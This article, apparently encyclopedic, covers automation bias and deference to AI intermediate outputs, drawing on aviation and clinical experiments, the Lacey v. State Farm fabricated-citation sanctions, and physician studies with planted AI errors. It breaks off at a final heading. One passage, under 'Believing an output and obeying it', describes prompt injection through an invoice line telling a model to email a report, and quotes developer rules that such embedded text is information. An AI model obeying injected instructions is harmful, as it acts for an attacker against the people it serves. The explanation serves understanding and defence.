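# Deference to model-generated intermediate outputs by downstream models and human reviewers

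## What an intermediate output is, and what deferring to one means

A growing share of what AI systems produce is intermediate output, which is material that another model or a person builds on. Examples include outlines, drafts, figures pulled from documents, plans, summaries, code changes, and verdicts on whether other work is correct. Deferring to an intermediate output means adopting it as it stands instead of using one's own judgement or checking it against the evidence. Psychologists have studied a similar habit, called automation bias, since the 1990s, first in pilots and later in doctors. In chains of language models, some of the reviewers are also models.

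An intermediate output is something a model produces for a later stage to use. For example, a company might use two language models to prepare a quarterly report on what it pays its suppliers. The first model extracts the amounts from two hundred invoices into a table, the second turns the table into a four-page report, and a finance manager reads the report and signs it. The table is an intermediate output, and so is the report until the manager signs it. The extracting model is upstream, the writing model is downstream, and the table passes between them at a handoff. A reviewer is any person or model that receives an intermediate output and could accept, correct or reject it. The writing model is therefore a reviewer, even if its instructions contain nothing about reviewing.

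Engineers call a fixed sequence of such stages a pipeline. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. It constantly produces intermediate outputs for itself and for other agents. Some pipelines include a gate, which is a check at a handoff that can stop or correct an output before the next stage uses it. The gate may be a person, a small program that adds up the invoice lines, or a judge model, which is a model used to assess whether another model's work is correct.

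Suppose the extracting model reads €18,400 on one invoice as €13,400. The writing model copies the figure and adds a sentence about falling costs, so the manager receives a wrong number with an explanation attached.

### Three reasons for an unchecked signature

The manager signs. An observer who sees only the signature cannot tell which of several quite different things has happened.

It may be justified reliance. Perhaps the manager knows from earlier quarters that the extraction gets two invoices in a thousand wrong, and that a typical mistake costs €200 to fix. The expected loss is then 40 cents an invoice, while five minutes of the manager's time costs several euros. More generally, a check is worth making when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that the output is wrong, *q* is the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* is the loss if the error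 goes through, and *c* is the cost of checking. If one invoice in twenty were wrong and a check caught nearly every error, *p* × *q* × *L* would be about €10, and the manager should check.

If the manager does not look in that second case, with the invoices one click away, that is a failure to check.

Or the manager may have received only the report. Careful reading can't then reveal that €13,400 should be €18,400, because the evidence wasn't passed on at an earlier handoff. The writing model is in the same position if the pipeline passes it the table without the invoices. A reader who has the documents but lacks expertise can also be unable to check a claim. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, points out that language models give advice across many fields in the same voice, and that a user who can't verify claims in a particular field has limited means of judging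 that advice.

The right remedy depends on which case it is. A warning to be careful might help a reviewer who has the invoices and ignores them, but it does nothing for one who never received them. To tell the cases apart, a researcher needs to know what information the reviewer had, how often the upstream stage was right and, ideally, what the reviewer would have concluded alone. Few records from ordinary work contain all of this information, which is why so much of the evidence comes from experiments.

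### Automation bias, from cockpits to clinics

The early experiments were in aviation. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer displays replace most of the dials, fly scenarios with built-in opportunities for automation-related error. They used "automation bias" to mean errors that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

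Those errors come in two kinds. An error of omission happens when people miss a problem because the automation did not flag it. An error of commission happens when people follow a wrong automated directive, either without verifying it or despite signs that it is wrong. In the invoice chain, signing for the misread €13,400 is an error of commission. If the extracting model had skipped an invoice without raising a warning, and the manager had not noticed the gap, that would be an error of omission.

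People also miss things without automation, so counting the errors they make with an aid does not show that the aid caused them. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes a direct comparison. Eighty students performed a simplified flight task in which they kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button at each waypoint on a map. Half had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, stayed silent on six and gave a wrong directive on six. Skitka told the students with the aid that it could fail, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

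Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, against 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They gave about eleven more correct responses than the other students on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. The gauges and the map were on the screen throughout, so students could always check the aid.

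The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Students who believed that following the aid made them more accurate made more errors, as did those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints.

Skitka tested remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Having a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every directive or telling participants that they must verify. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not reduce errors of omission, where there was no message to distrust.

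Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) brought this work together with research on complacency, the tendency to monitor automation too little. In Okumura's summary, they explain both by how people allocate attention, with verification most likely to lapse under cognitive load. People with several tasks attend to the ones that seem to need it, so they are less likely to check a system that usually works.

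*Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, a thesis by Goddard (2012), provides the fullest medical evidence from that period. Goddard also published its systematic review with colleagues as a journal article. The review kept 74 studies from 13,821 papers, mostly from healthcare and aviation. Four of the healthcare studies, three of them on computer readings of electrocardiograms, were similar enough to pool. Clinicians who received wrong computer output made a wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases, compared with 172 of 407 for those without it. The pooled estimate was a 26% higher risk, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 44%.

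Clinicians without the computer's output were wrong 42% of the time on these difficult cases, which means much of the agreement with bad advice would have occurred anyway. Goddard therefore treats switching, where a clinician changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice, as the clearer measure. Switching occurred in 6% to 11% of cases in four studies that recorded answers before and after the advice. In one of them, clinicians changed wrong diagnoses to right ones in 12% of cases and right ones to wrong ones in 6%.

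Some of the early figures conflict. Goddard lists omission errors at 55% and no commission errors for an aviation study by Mosier and colleagues, apparently the cockpit experiment above or an earlier report of it. But Parasuraman and Manzey report that every pilot acted on the false warning.

The reviews agree more closely on the causes. People tend to favour the automated answer when they have a heavy workload or little time, although Goddard also found a study in which harder trials made people inspect the data more closely. People also miss more failures when a system is highly but not perfectly reliable, while a less reliable system can keep them alert. Someone who has opened the source document fifty times and found nothing wrong has learned, correctly, that opening it is usually a waste of time, but the fifty-first document may contain an error.

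The effort of verifying also enters the calculation, as *c* in the invoice example, and the way a system presents its advice can change that effort. Goddard found studies in which crowded screens and prominent advice increased the bias. Showing an up-to-date confidence level beside each piece of advice reduced it. In one study, displays that described the state of the aircraft rather than telling the pilot what to do also reduced it. Results on accountability were mixed. Two studies found that making people answerable for their decisions helped. In another, it had no effect, but people who already felt accountable made fewer errors.

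The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that evidence of it in work with generative AI has accumulated since the previous edition in January 2025. The size and persistence of the bias vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. The report describes the human preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of the bias. It lists several remedies, including helping users to form accurate expectations of a system, making them think slowly before they answer, and running "reliance drills", with which an organisation can monitor its staff for over-reliance. It also notes that people hand work to AI because it is convenient, so a rule that makes them do the work themselves gives up part of the benefit. Researchers have little access to records of real use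 and few long-term studies.

The form of the advice has changed since the cockpit studies. Unlike a warning light, a language model gives fluent reasons along with its answer, and Okumura says these explanations make the advice more credible. That is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that had directly tested whether generative models make automation bias more likely.

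All of this research concerns people. Fatigue and the wish to save effort explain much of the behavior of a student operating a joystick. Claims about models as reviewers need separate evidence, because there is no reason to assume that the same factors explain why a language model copies a wrong figure.

### What deference does to accuracy

Skitka's aided students made new mistakes but still did better overall. A simple example shows how that can happen and when a review helps. Suppose an upstream model answers 100 items and gets 85 right. A reviewer working alone would get 80 right, and the two make their errors independently. Both are then right on 68 items (0.85 × 0.80), only the model on 17, only the reviewer on 12, and neither on 3. The table shows how many final answers are right under three ways of reviewing, assuming the last three items stay wrong.

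| Who is right alone | Items | Reviewer always follows the model | Reviewer ignores the model | Reviewer always picks the right answer of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Only the model | 17 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Only the reviewer | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Neither | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total right** | **100** | **85** | **80** | **97** |

Full deference raises the reviewer's score from 80 to 85. For the reviewer this is a gain. For the organisation that pays for the review it is worth nothing, since the model's answers would have scored 85 with no reviewer at all. What a review can add lies between 85 and 97, and it depends entirely on the 29 items where exactly one of the two is right. (The 97 also depends on independence, and falls when the reviewer and the model tend to fail on the same items.)

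A reviewer can weigh every disagreement and still not reach that range. If the reviewer accepts the model's answer on 10 of the 17 items where it is right, but also on 5 of the 12 where it is wrong, the score is 68 + 10 + 7, which is 85 again. A more discerning reviewer who accepts 15 of the 17 and only 4 of the 12 scores 91.

An override occurs when a reviewer who would have been right alone switches to the upstream stage's wrong answer. The override rate is the share of items a reviewer gets right alone that it gets wrong after seeing the upstream output. A reviewer who always follows the model has 12 overrides out of 80 such items, or 15%. The hard-working reviewer, with the same score of 85, has 5 (about 6%), and the discerning reviewer has 4 (5%).

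The override rate leaves out the items where the output corrects a reviewer's mistake. A reviewer who ignores the model has a perfect override rate of zero but the lowest score in the table, because they miss 17 corrections. The rate also depends on the upstream model's accuracy. If the model's errors are independent of the reviewer's, a reviewer who copies everything has an override rate equal to the model's error rate, which is 15% here and would be 2% if the model were right on 98 items in 100. A low rate can therefore come from careful reviewing or from blindly copying a very good model.

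In Goddard's own experiment, 26 British general practitioners each wrote prescriptions for 20 simulated patients, saw computer advice, and could then change what they had prescribed. Goddard had set the advice to be right 70% of the time.

| Before advice | After advice | Prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 235 |
| Wrong | Right | 68 |
| Right | Wrong | 27 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 190 |

After seeing the advice, the doctors went from 262 right answers out of 520 (50.4%) to 303 (58.3%). They corrected 68 wrong prescriptions but changed 27 of the 262 right ones to wrong ones, an override rate of about 10%. They would have scored 70% by copying every suggestion, so on average they deferred too little, even though deferring sometimes made them give up right answers. The sample was small and very few of the doctors Goddard approached took part, so the percentages are weak evidence about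 doctors in general.

The rate also depends on the denominator. The same 27 prescriptions are 5% of all cases, 10% of the answers that were right at first, and 17% of the cases in which the advice was wrong. All three measures are legitimate and studies use each of them, so it is easy to compare figures with different denominators by mistake.

To count overrides this way, an experimenter has to collect the reviewer's answer before showing them the output, and committing to an answer may make people more inclined to keep it. Comparing separate groups with and without the output avoids that problem but does not show which individual answers changed.

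### Believing an output and obeying it

So far, deferring to an intermediate output has meant believing it, as when the reviewer takes €13,400 to be the amount on the invoice. An intermediate output can also contain instructions, and deferring to those means treating them as authoritative and following them. For example, if one of the invoices included the line "send a copy of this report to the following address", the extracting model might copy it into the table, and the writing model might act on it if it had access to email. When an attacker deliberately hides commands in material that a model will read, security researchers call it prompt injection.

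A model can believe a claim without following an instruction, or the reverse. A writing model may rightly refuse to email anyone and still print the wrong amount. It may also follow its operator's legitimate instruction to use the table while doubting one of the entries.

The developers' published rules deal mainly with whose instructions a model should follow. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 announcement of the document that sets out how it wants its model Claude to behave, lists Claude's "principals", the parties whose instructions count: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and end users. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, exclude tool results, documents and search results from that group. Claude should treat instructions in such material as information, not commands, and should treat what it gets back from agents it delegates work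 to the same way. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, also give tool outputs and quoted text no authority by default.

There is much less guidance on belief. Askell and Carlsmith ask for good judgement. For example, Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. That is a sensible starting point, but it does not specify when a writing model should go back to the invoices, so a model could respect every line of authority in both documents and still pass on the €13,400.

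In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, a term the article itself uses. After a postponement in 2026, the article applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products.

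## Lacey v. State Farm: an AI-written outline passed between two law firms

In April 2025, an outline written with AI tools went from one law firm to another and then into a court filing, and none of the lawyers who handled it checked its citations. The episode is unusually well documented because the special master, a retired judge the court had appointed to handle part of the dispute, made the lawyers explain under oath what they had done and attached their statements to his May 2025 order.

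Jackie Lacey sued her insurer, State Farm, over its handling of a claim. State Farm withheld some internal notes as privileged, meaning legally confidential. Michael Wilner, the special master, held a hearing on 7 April and asked each side for a short brief on whether he should read the disputed documents himself. Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Lacey.

### The outline

Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, had a trial starting on 14 April, the day the brief was due. He emailed K&L Gates notes and an outline of the arguments instead of writing the brief. He had done some of the research with CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, two legal research products with AI features, and with Google's Gemini. He did not tell K&L Gates he had used these tools, and nobody there asked.

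The K&L Gates associate who drafted the brief found more cases on Westlaw, a database of court decisions, and confirmed that each one was valid and supported his point. He did not check the cases in the outline this way. He had once worked at Ellis George, thought highly of its standards, and believed that someone there had already checked them. A K&L Gates partner made general comments on the draft and presumed that someone would check the citations before filing. Copeland assumed that the people drafting the brief would check them. Ellis George filed the brief on 14 April.

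About nine of its 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited authorities did not exist, according to ABA Journal's *Sanctions imposed for 'collective debacle' involving AI hallucinations and 2 firms*. The lawyers later swore to a list of ten problems, which fall into three groups.

| Problem | Citations | Check that would have found it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 2 | Look up the citation |
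| The case exists, but the quotation is false or should not be in quotation marks | 6 | Search the decision for the quoted words |
| The page number is wrong or missing | 2 | Find the passage in the decision |

These checks are cheap. The non-profit Free Law Project runs a free tool that finds the case a citation points to, and since 2024 it has offered developers a version that checks every citation in a brief at once. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that such a lookup does not show whether a real case supports the point, so someone still has to read the case carefully. If each citation took five minutes on Westlaw and the associate's time cost $500 an hour, checking all 27 would have taken two and a quarter hours and cost about $1,125. The firms had to pay $31,100, so on money alone the check was worth making if the chance of errors this serious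 was above roughly 4%.

The K&L Gates lawyers may well have put the chance lower than that. They had worked with Copeland for years, and the outline looked like those lawyers routinely send each other. This differs from the automation bias Skitka studied, because her students knew a machine was advising them, while the lawyers thought they were relying on a colleague. K&L Gates's AI policy blocked its lawyers from using such tools without training, but it did not address AI-generated research emailed by another firm.

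If Copeland had disclosed the tools, his colleagues would have had a reason to raise their estimate. Whether they would then have checked is less certain. Copeland himself knew where the citations came from. He had also read the California State Bar's guidance on generative AI and understood that he had a duty to double-check its sources, and he still passed them on unchecked. (He could not say whether a tool had produced the errors or he had introduced some of them while copying. Wilner attributed them to AI.)

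### Correcting only what was flagged

Wilner read the brief that afternoon and could not confirm two citations. One was a long quotation from *National Steel Products*, a real decision that does not contain the quoted words. The other was *Booth v. Allstate*, a case he could not find. He emailed the lawyers at about four o'clock to ask about both. At around six they filed a corrected version, and the associate's covering email described the two references as "inadvertently included".

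About half a dozen AI errors remained. Wilner's email had not mentioned the other nonexistent case, *Davis v. City of Santa Ana*, or the false quotations attributed to several real decisions.

This was the easiest time to find the remaining errors, because the lawyers now had direct evidence that something was wrong with the research. Wilner had looked up only some of the cases and had found one that didn't exist and one with invented wording, which made it much more likely that others were bad too. But the email named two citations and looked like a complete list. The K&L Gates partner, by his own account, was confident that the trouble was mostly limited to what Wilner had identified, and he thought formatting and upload problems that day had probably caused it.

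Even the corrections were incomplete. The lawyers replaced the false quotation from *National Steel Products* with a genuine one but kept the old page number, which was wrong for the new quotation. They also kept the sentence saying that California courts are especially sceptical of broad privilege claims in cases like this one, but replaced its citation to *Booth* with an Arizona Supreme Court decision.

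The next day Wilner ordered the lawyers to explain themselves and to review every citation in the original brief. They returned the full list of problems within three days.

Other lawyers have made similar mistakes after a warning. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) describes a Delaware case decided in November 2026, in which a lawyer removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. Some corrections have added new fabrications. In a New York appeal described in the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, the first brief cited six nonexistent cases. Counsel admitted "a serious error" in the reply brief but cited more nonexistent cases in it, and the appeal papers contained 23 fake citations in all. In June 2026 Masnick reported on another corrected brief with additional fake cases. Scientific American's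 *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to do it again and then cited nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence.

A lawyer can avoid leaving old errors in place by treating a flagged citation as a sign that the document may contain other errors, and checking everything that came from the same source. To avoid adding new errors, the lawyer also needs to check the replacement citations.

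### The reader who looked up the cases

Wilner was the third reader to receive the AI-generated research, after the drafters and the lawyers who finalised the brief. He wrote that the authorities had initially "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" him. He discovered the problem only because he wanted to learn more about the decisions and looked them up on Westlaw. The lawyers could have done the same at any point in the previous five days.

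Wilner had little reason to suspect the text itself. It was a finished brief from two established firms, with citations in the usual form and statements of law that were broadly right. The lawyers raised this last point in their defence, and Wilner agreed that the fabrications "weren't too far off the mark", though he thought it a weak excuse. A reader who knows the law is less likely to question an invented case if it is cited for a correct statement of law.

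The usual check by the other side was also missing, because both sides had to file on the same day, with no replies. State Farm's lawyers therefore could not answer the brief and expose its faulty citations.

In 2026 that check did work, this time against State Farm. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026) reported in August that lawyers for a Los Angeles homeowner had found fabricated authorities in the insurer's filings in a different lawsuit. Capriel's *State Farm Attys Admit Filing Motions Full Of AI Hallucinations* (2026) also reported that the insurer's outside firm had admitted filing them. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658* (2026), one of the firm's lawyers said she had used a legal AI tool called Irys and had not verified some citations, and the firm apologised and filed corrected versions. A judge ordered the attorney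 to pay $999.99, which Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* notes is one cent below the amount that triggers a mandatory notice to the State Bar.

Wilner wrote that he had come close to putting the invented material into a judicial order. Something similar seems to have happened in Georgia. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, reported that an appeals court there had vacated a judge's order siding with a party who had apparently relied on fake AI-generated citations. It appeared to be the first known ruling of its kind.

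### Who was at fault

Wilner held both firms responsible. He identified three failures: Copeland's undisclosed use of AI, the lack of any citation check on the original brief, and the refiling of a defective brief without adequate disclosure. He thought the last was perhaps the worst. He found that the three together amounted to reckless conduct "tantamount to bad faith".

K&L Gates had argued that it should face no sanctions. None of its lawyers had used AI on the brief, it had no reason to doubt a trusted co-counsel, and it had neither signed nor filed the document. Wilner accepted that its lawyers had not known about the AI, and said that Copeland had put them "in harm's way" by not telling them. But they had still failed to check research that they put into a brief, and had then missed the chance to fix it. (The order attributes the refiling to K&L Gates. The sworn statements say that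 Copeland filed the corrected brief and the K&L Gates associate sent the explanation.)

Wilner struck all versions of the brief and denied the discovery relief Lacey had sought, so she got neither the documents nor his private review. He ordered the firms to pay a total of $31,100, about $26,100 for his fees and $5,000 towards State Farm's legal costs. He imposed no penalty on any individual lawyer, calling the affair a "collective debacle". Lacey did not have to pay any of this, but she lost the motion because of an error she had no part in and was in no position to catch.

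Making both firms liable for the whole sum gives each a reason to ask what the other has checked, which suits a chain in which everyone had assumed somebody else was checking. Courts do not always divide the blame this way. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-generated authorities, but sanctioned only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute, but still took responsibility for its errors. Late receipt makes checking harder, but the K&L Gates associate had the outline for two days before he sent out a draft, and he used Westlaw in that time to check his own cases.

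### How often this happens

The Lacey case shows that AI-generated research can pass through several qualified lawyers, all with the means to check it, when each trusts the person who sent it. A single case can't show how often this happens. The account also rests largely on statements by lawyers who were facing sanctions and had an incentive to describe an honest mistake, although Wilner said he had no reason to doubt them. We also can't know whether the lawyers would have acted differently if a note on the outline had said that AI helped write it, whereas an experimenter can test the effect of a label on a model by showing it the same answer with and without one.

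The best count of similar filings comes from Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, whose database covers legal decisions in cases where generative AI produced fake citations or other invented content. It listed 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people representing themselves, Hicks reports, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Both groups could have looked up whether a case exists, but judging whether a real case supports an argument often takes legal training. In Britain, a barrister's separate tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, as Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

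Such counts are hard to turn into a rate. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from a company that sells legal software, compared an earlier count of more than 955 American cases with the roughly 40 million cases filed in the United States since January 2023, or about one in 41,000. But that rate includes only the fabrications that somebody caught, and most of the 40 million cases may not have involved AI. To learn how often lawyers defer to AI-generated research, a researcher would need to know how many drafts contained a false citation and how many of those a lawyer corrected before filing, which court records don't show.

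Charlotin does not think there are that many cases, all things considered, and the numbers have been falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, AI output now contains fewer errors to begin with, and we can infer little from the figures about whether lawyers have become more careful.

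Some of the decline could also come from errors becoming harder to notice. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Six of the ten problems on the Lacey lawyers' list were already of that kind, and checking only that each case existed would have missed all six.

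## Physicians given wrong AI drafts and diagnoses

Medical researchers give physicians a batch of AI-written drafts or diagnoses, some of them deliberately wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones the physicians accept. The researchers can therefore count the errors that physicians miss, whereas court records contain only the false citations that somebody noticed. In most of these experiments, the physicians accept a large share of the wrong drafts or diagnoses. But planted errors differ from those models make on their own, and studies without planted errors give milder results.

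### Drafted replies to patients

Many patients can write to their doctor through an online portal, and some health systems use a language model to draft the replies. A clinician is supposed to review each draft before sending it.

Biro and colleagues tested that review in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. In the fourth, a child had the typical signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, but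 the draft offered general advice about stomach viruses.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the wrong drafts on average. At least 13 missed each error, and only five noticed the problem with the reply about the child. One corrected all four drafts. Between 35% and 45% sent each wrong draft unchanged.

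At least 13 physicians left each error in place, but at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four physicians edited each wrong draft and missed the error. A hospital that treats edits as proof of review would count those physicians as careful reviewers.

Afterwards, 75% of the physicians called the drafts safe to use and 90% said they trusted them. Their trust had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts contained no planted error. Biro and colleagues suggest that these good drafts may have lowered the physicians' vigilance. The two missed emergencies were also hard to find by proofreading, because nothing in the draft looked wrong and the physician had to assess the patient's message independently. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, likewise describes omissions as especially difficult to spot, because the reader has to recognise what is absent. But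 most physicians also missed the misspelled medicine, which was visible in the draft.

The physicians never answered the messages without a draft, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the blood clot anyway. Human review can work much better than this. *For the record* cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

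In daily practice, clinicians leave most drafts unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) analysed the system logs of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024, and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the model's instructions. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found an average use rate of 20% at Stanford.

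These figures are weak evidence that clinicians are more sceptical at work than in a simulation, because a clinician can ignore a draft without reading it. The New York system also produced drafts for every incoming message, and 80% of the messages received no reply. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, a draft counted as used when the clinician pressed a button labelled "Start with Draft". The researchers suggest that the low figure may partly reflect a poor fit with the clinicians' routine and the effort of reading a constant stream of AI text. Using a draft saved little time, with a median response time of 331 seconds against 355 for a reply written from scratch. The data don't show how often drafts were wrong, or whether the clinicians who used them noticed the errors.

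Clinicians' low use of AI drafts limits how many errors can reach patients. Suppose 20 drafts in every 1,000 contain a serious error, and clinicians use one draft in five regardless of its quality. They would use about four of the 20 wrong drafts. If they then missed two thirds of the errors, as the physicians in Biro's study did, they would send two or three wrong replies. If they used every draft, they would send about 13. Better drafts would contain fewer errors, but clinicians would probably use more of them, so patients would lose some of this unintended protection.

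Clinicians catch some model errors in real use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that nearly all drafts in live pilots needed editing before clinicians sent them. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large-scale study of a patient portal in which physicians spent extra time editing drafts that contained errors and unnecessary details.

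### Mammograms and the value of experience

A wrong diagnosis differs from a badly drafted letter because the reviewer usually has the expertise to reach a diagnosis alone. The usual benchmark is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers wrote a suggested grade for each image, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

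| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell by 37 percentage points among very experienced radiologists and by 60 among inexperienced ones. Even the very experienced group then gave the wrong grade more than half the time.

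The middle column shows the radiologists' accuracy with correct advice, not their normal accuracy, as *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes clear. If an inexperienced radiologist would have graded 60% correctly alone, 20 points of the 60-point drop would come from losing good advice and 40 from getting bad advice.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is a smaller study that does include readings without AI. Nine readers looked at 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain, once with AI markings and once without. Some of the markings pointed to aneurysms that were not there. The inexperienced readers called the scans with these false markings unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they read the same scans without AI. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 without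 AI to 14 with it, and the very experienced readers stayed at 19. This suggests that experts who can judge the image independently need the markings less. However, each group had only 30 readings, and a larger sample may show that false markings affect experts too.

Experts can also be misled when the AI marks nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. These are errors of omission, like those Skitka's students made when their monitoring aid gave no alert, and the readers again had the evidence in front of them.

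Part of this deference occurs whether the advice comes from an AI or a person. The same review describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians identical wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by similar amounts under both labels. That fits the Lacey case, where the lawyers trusted research because it came from a respected colleague.

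Radiologists who work with a real AI system can still do better overall. In a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support than without it. The radiologists may well have followed some wrong prompts, but the correct ones more than made up for it.

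### Physicians trained to question AI

If experience gives only partial protection, training in the weaknesses of AI might add to it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included practice in critically evaluating a model's output. In the summer of 2025, the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as well as ordinary medical resources. Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

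Three graders, who did not know which group a physician was in, scored the answers for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given the altered ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group, compared with 76.1% in the other group.

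These averages understate the effect on the altered cases because they cover all six cases, three of which had sound advice in both groups. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the second group averaged about 62% on the altered ones, a drop of 23 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

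The course did not prevent the harm but may have reduced it. Every participant had taken the course, so the study had no untrained group for comparison. Skitka's students followed fewer wrong directives after training, although they had practised on a much simpler task.

The trial also had no group that worked without AI. Its control group received correct advice from a capable model, so the 14 points are the difference between correct advice and advice that was wrong half the time. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement of a seminar on this research, incorrectly describes the 14 points as a drop "relative to unassisted physicians".

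An earlier trial by the same team did compare physicians using GPT-4o with physicians using only conventional resources. LUMS, the university in Lahore where Qazi works, reports that 58 physicians took part and that those with GPT-4o averaged 71%, against 43% for the others. If unaided physicians in the later trial had also scored around 43%, then physicians given advice with errors in half the cases would still have done far better than those given no advice. This is only a possibility, because the two trials had different participants and may have used cases of different difficulty, but it shows how much the choice of control group matters.

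Results from elsewhere are less favourable to AI help. In an American trial with 50 physicians, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This suggests that the physicians with access rejected, overlooked or never asked for much correct advice. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI advice improved physicians' diagnoses whether it came before or after their own first opinion, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the physicians with AI again did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Making physicians more suspicious of every recommendation could therefore lead them to miss more correct diagnoses than it helps them make.

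### A warning light from three other models

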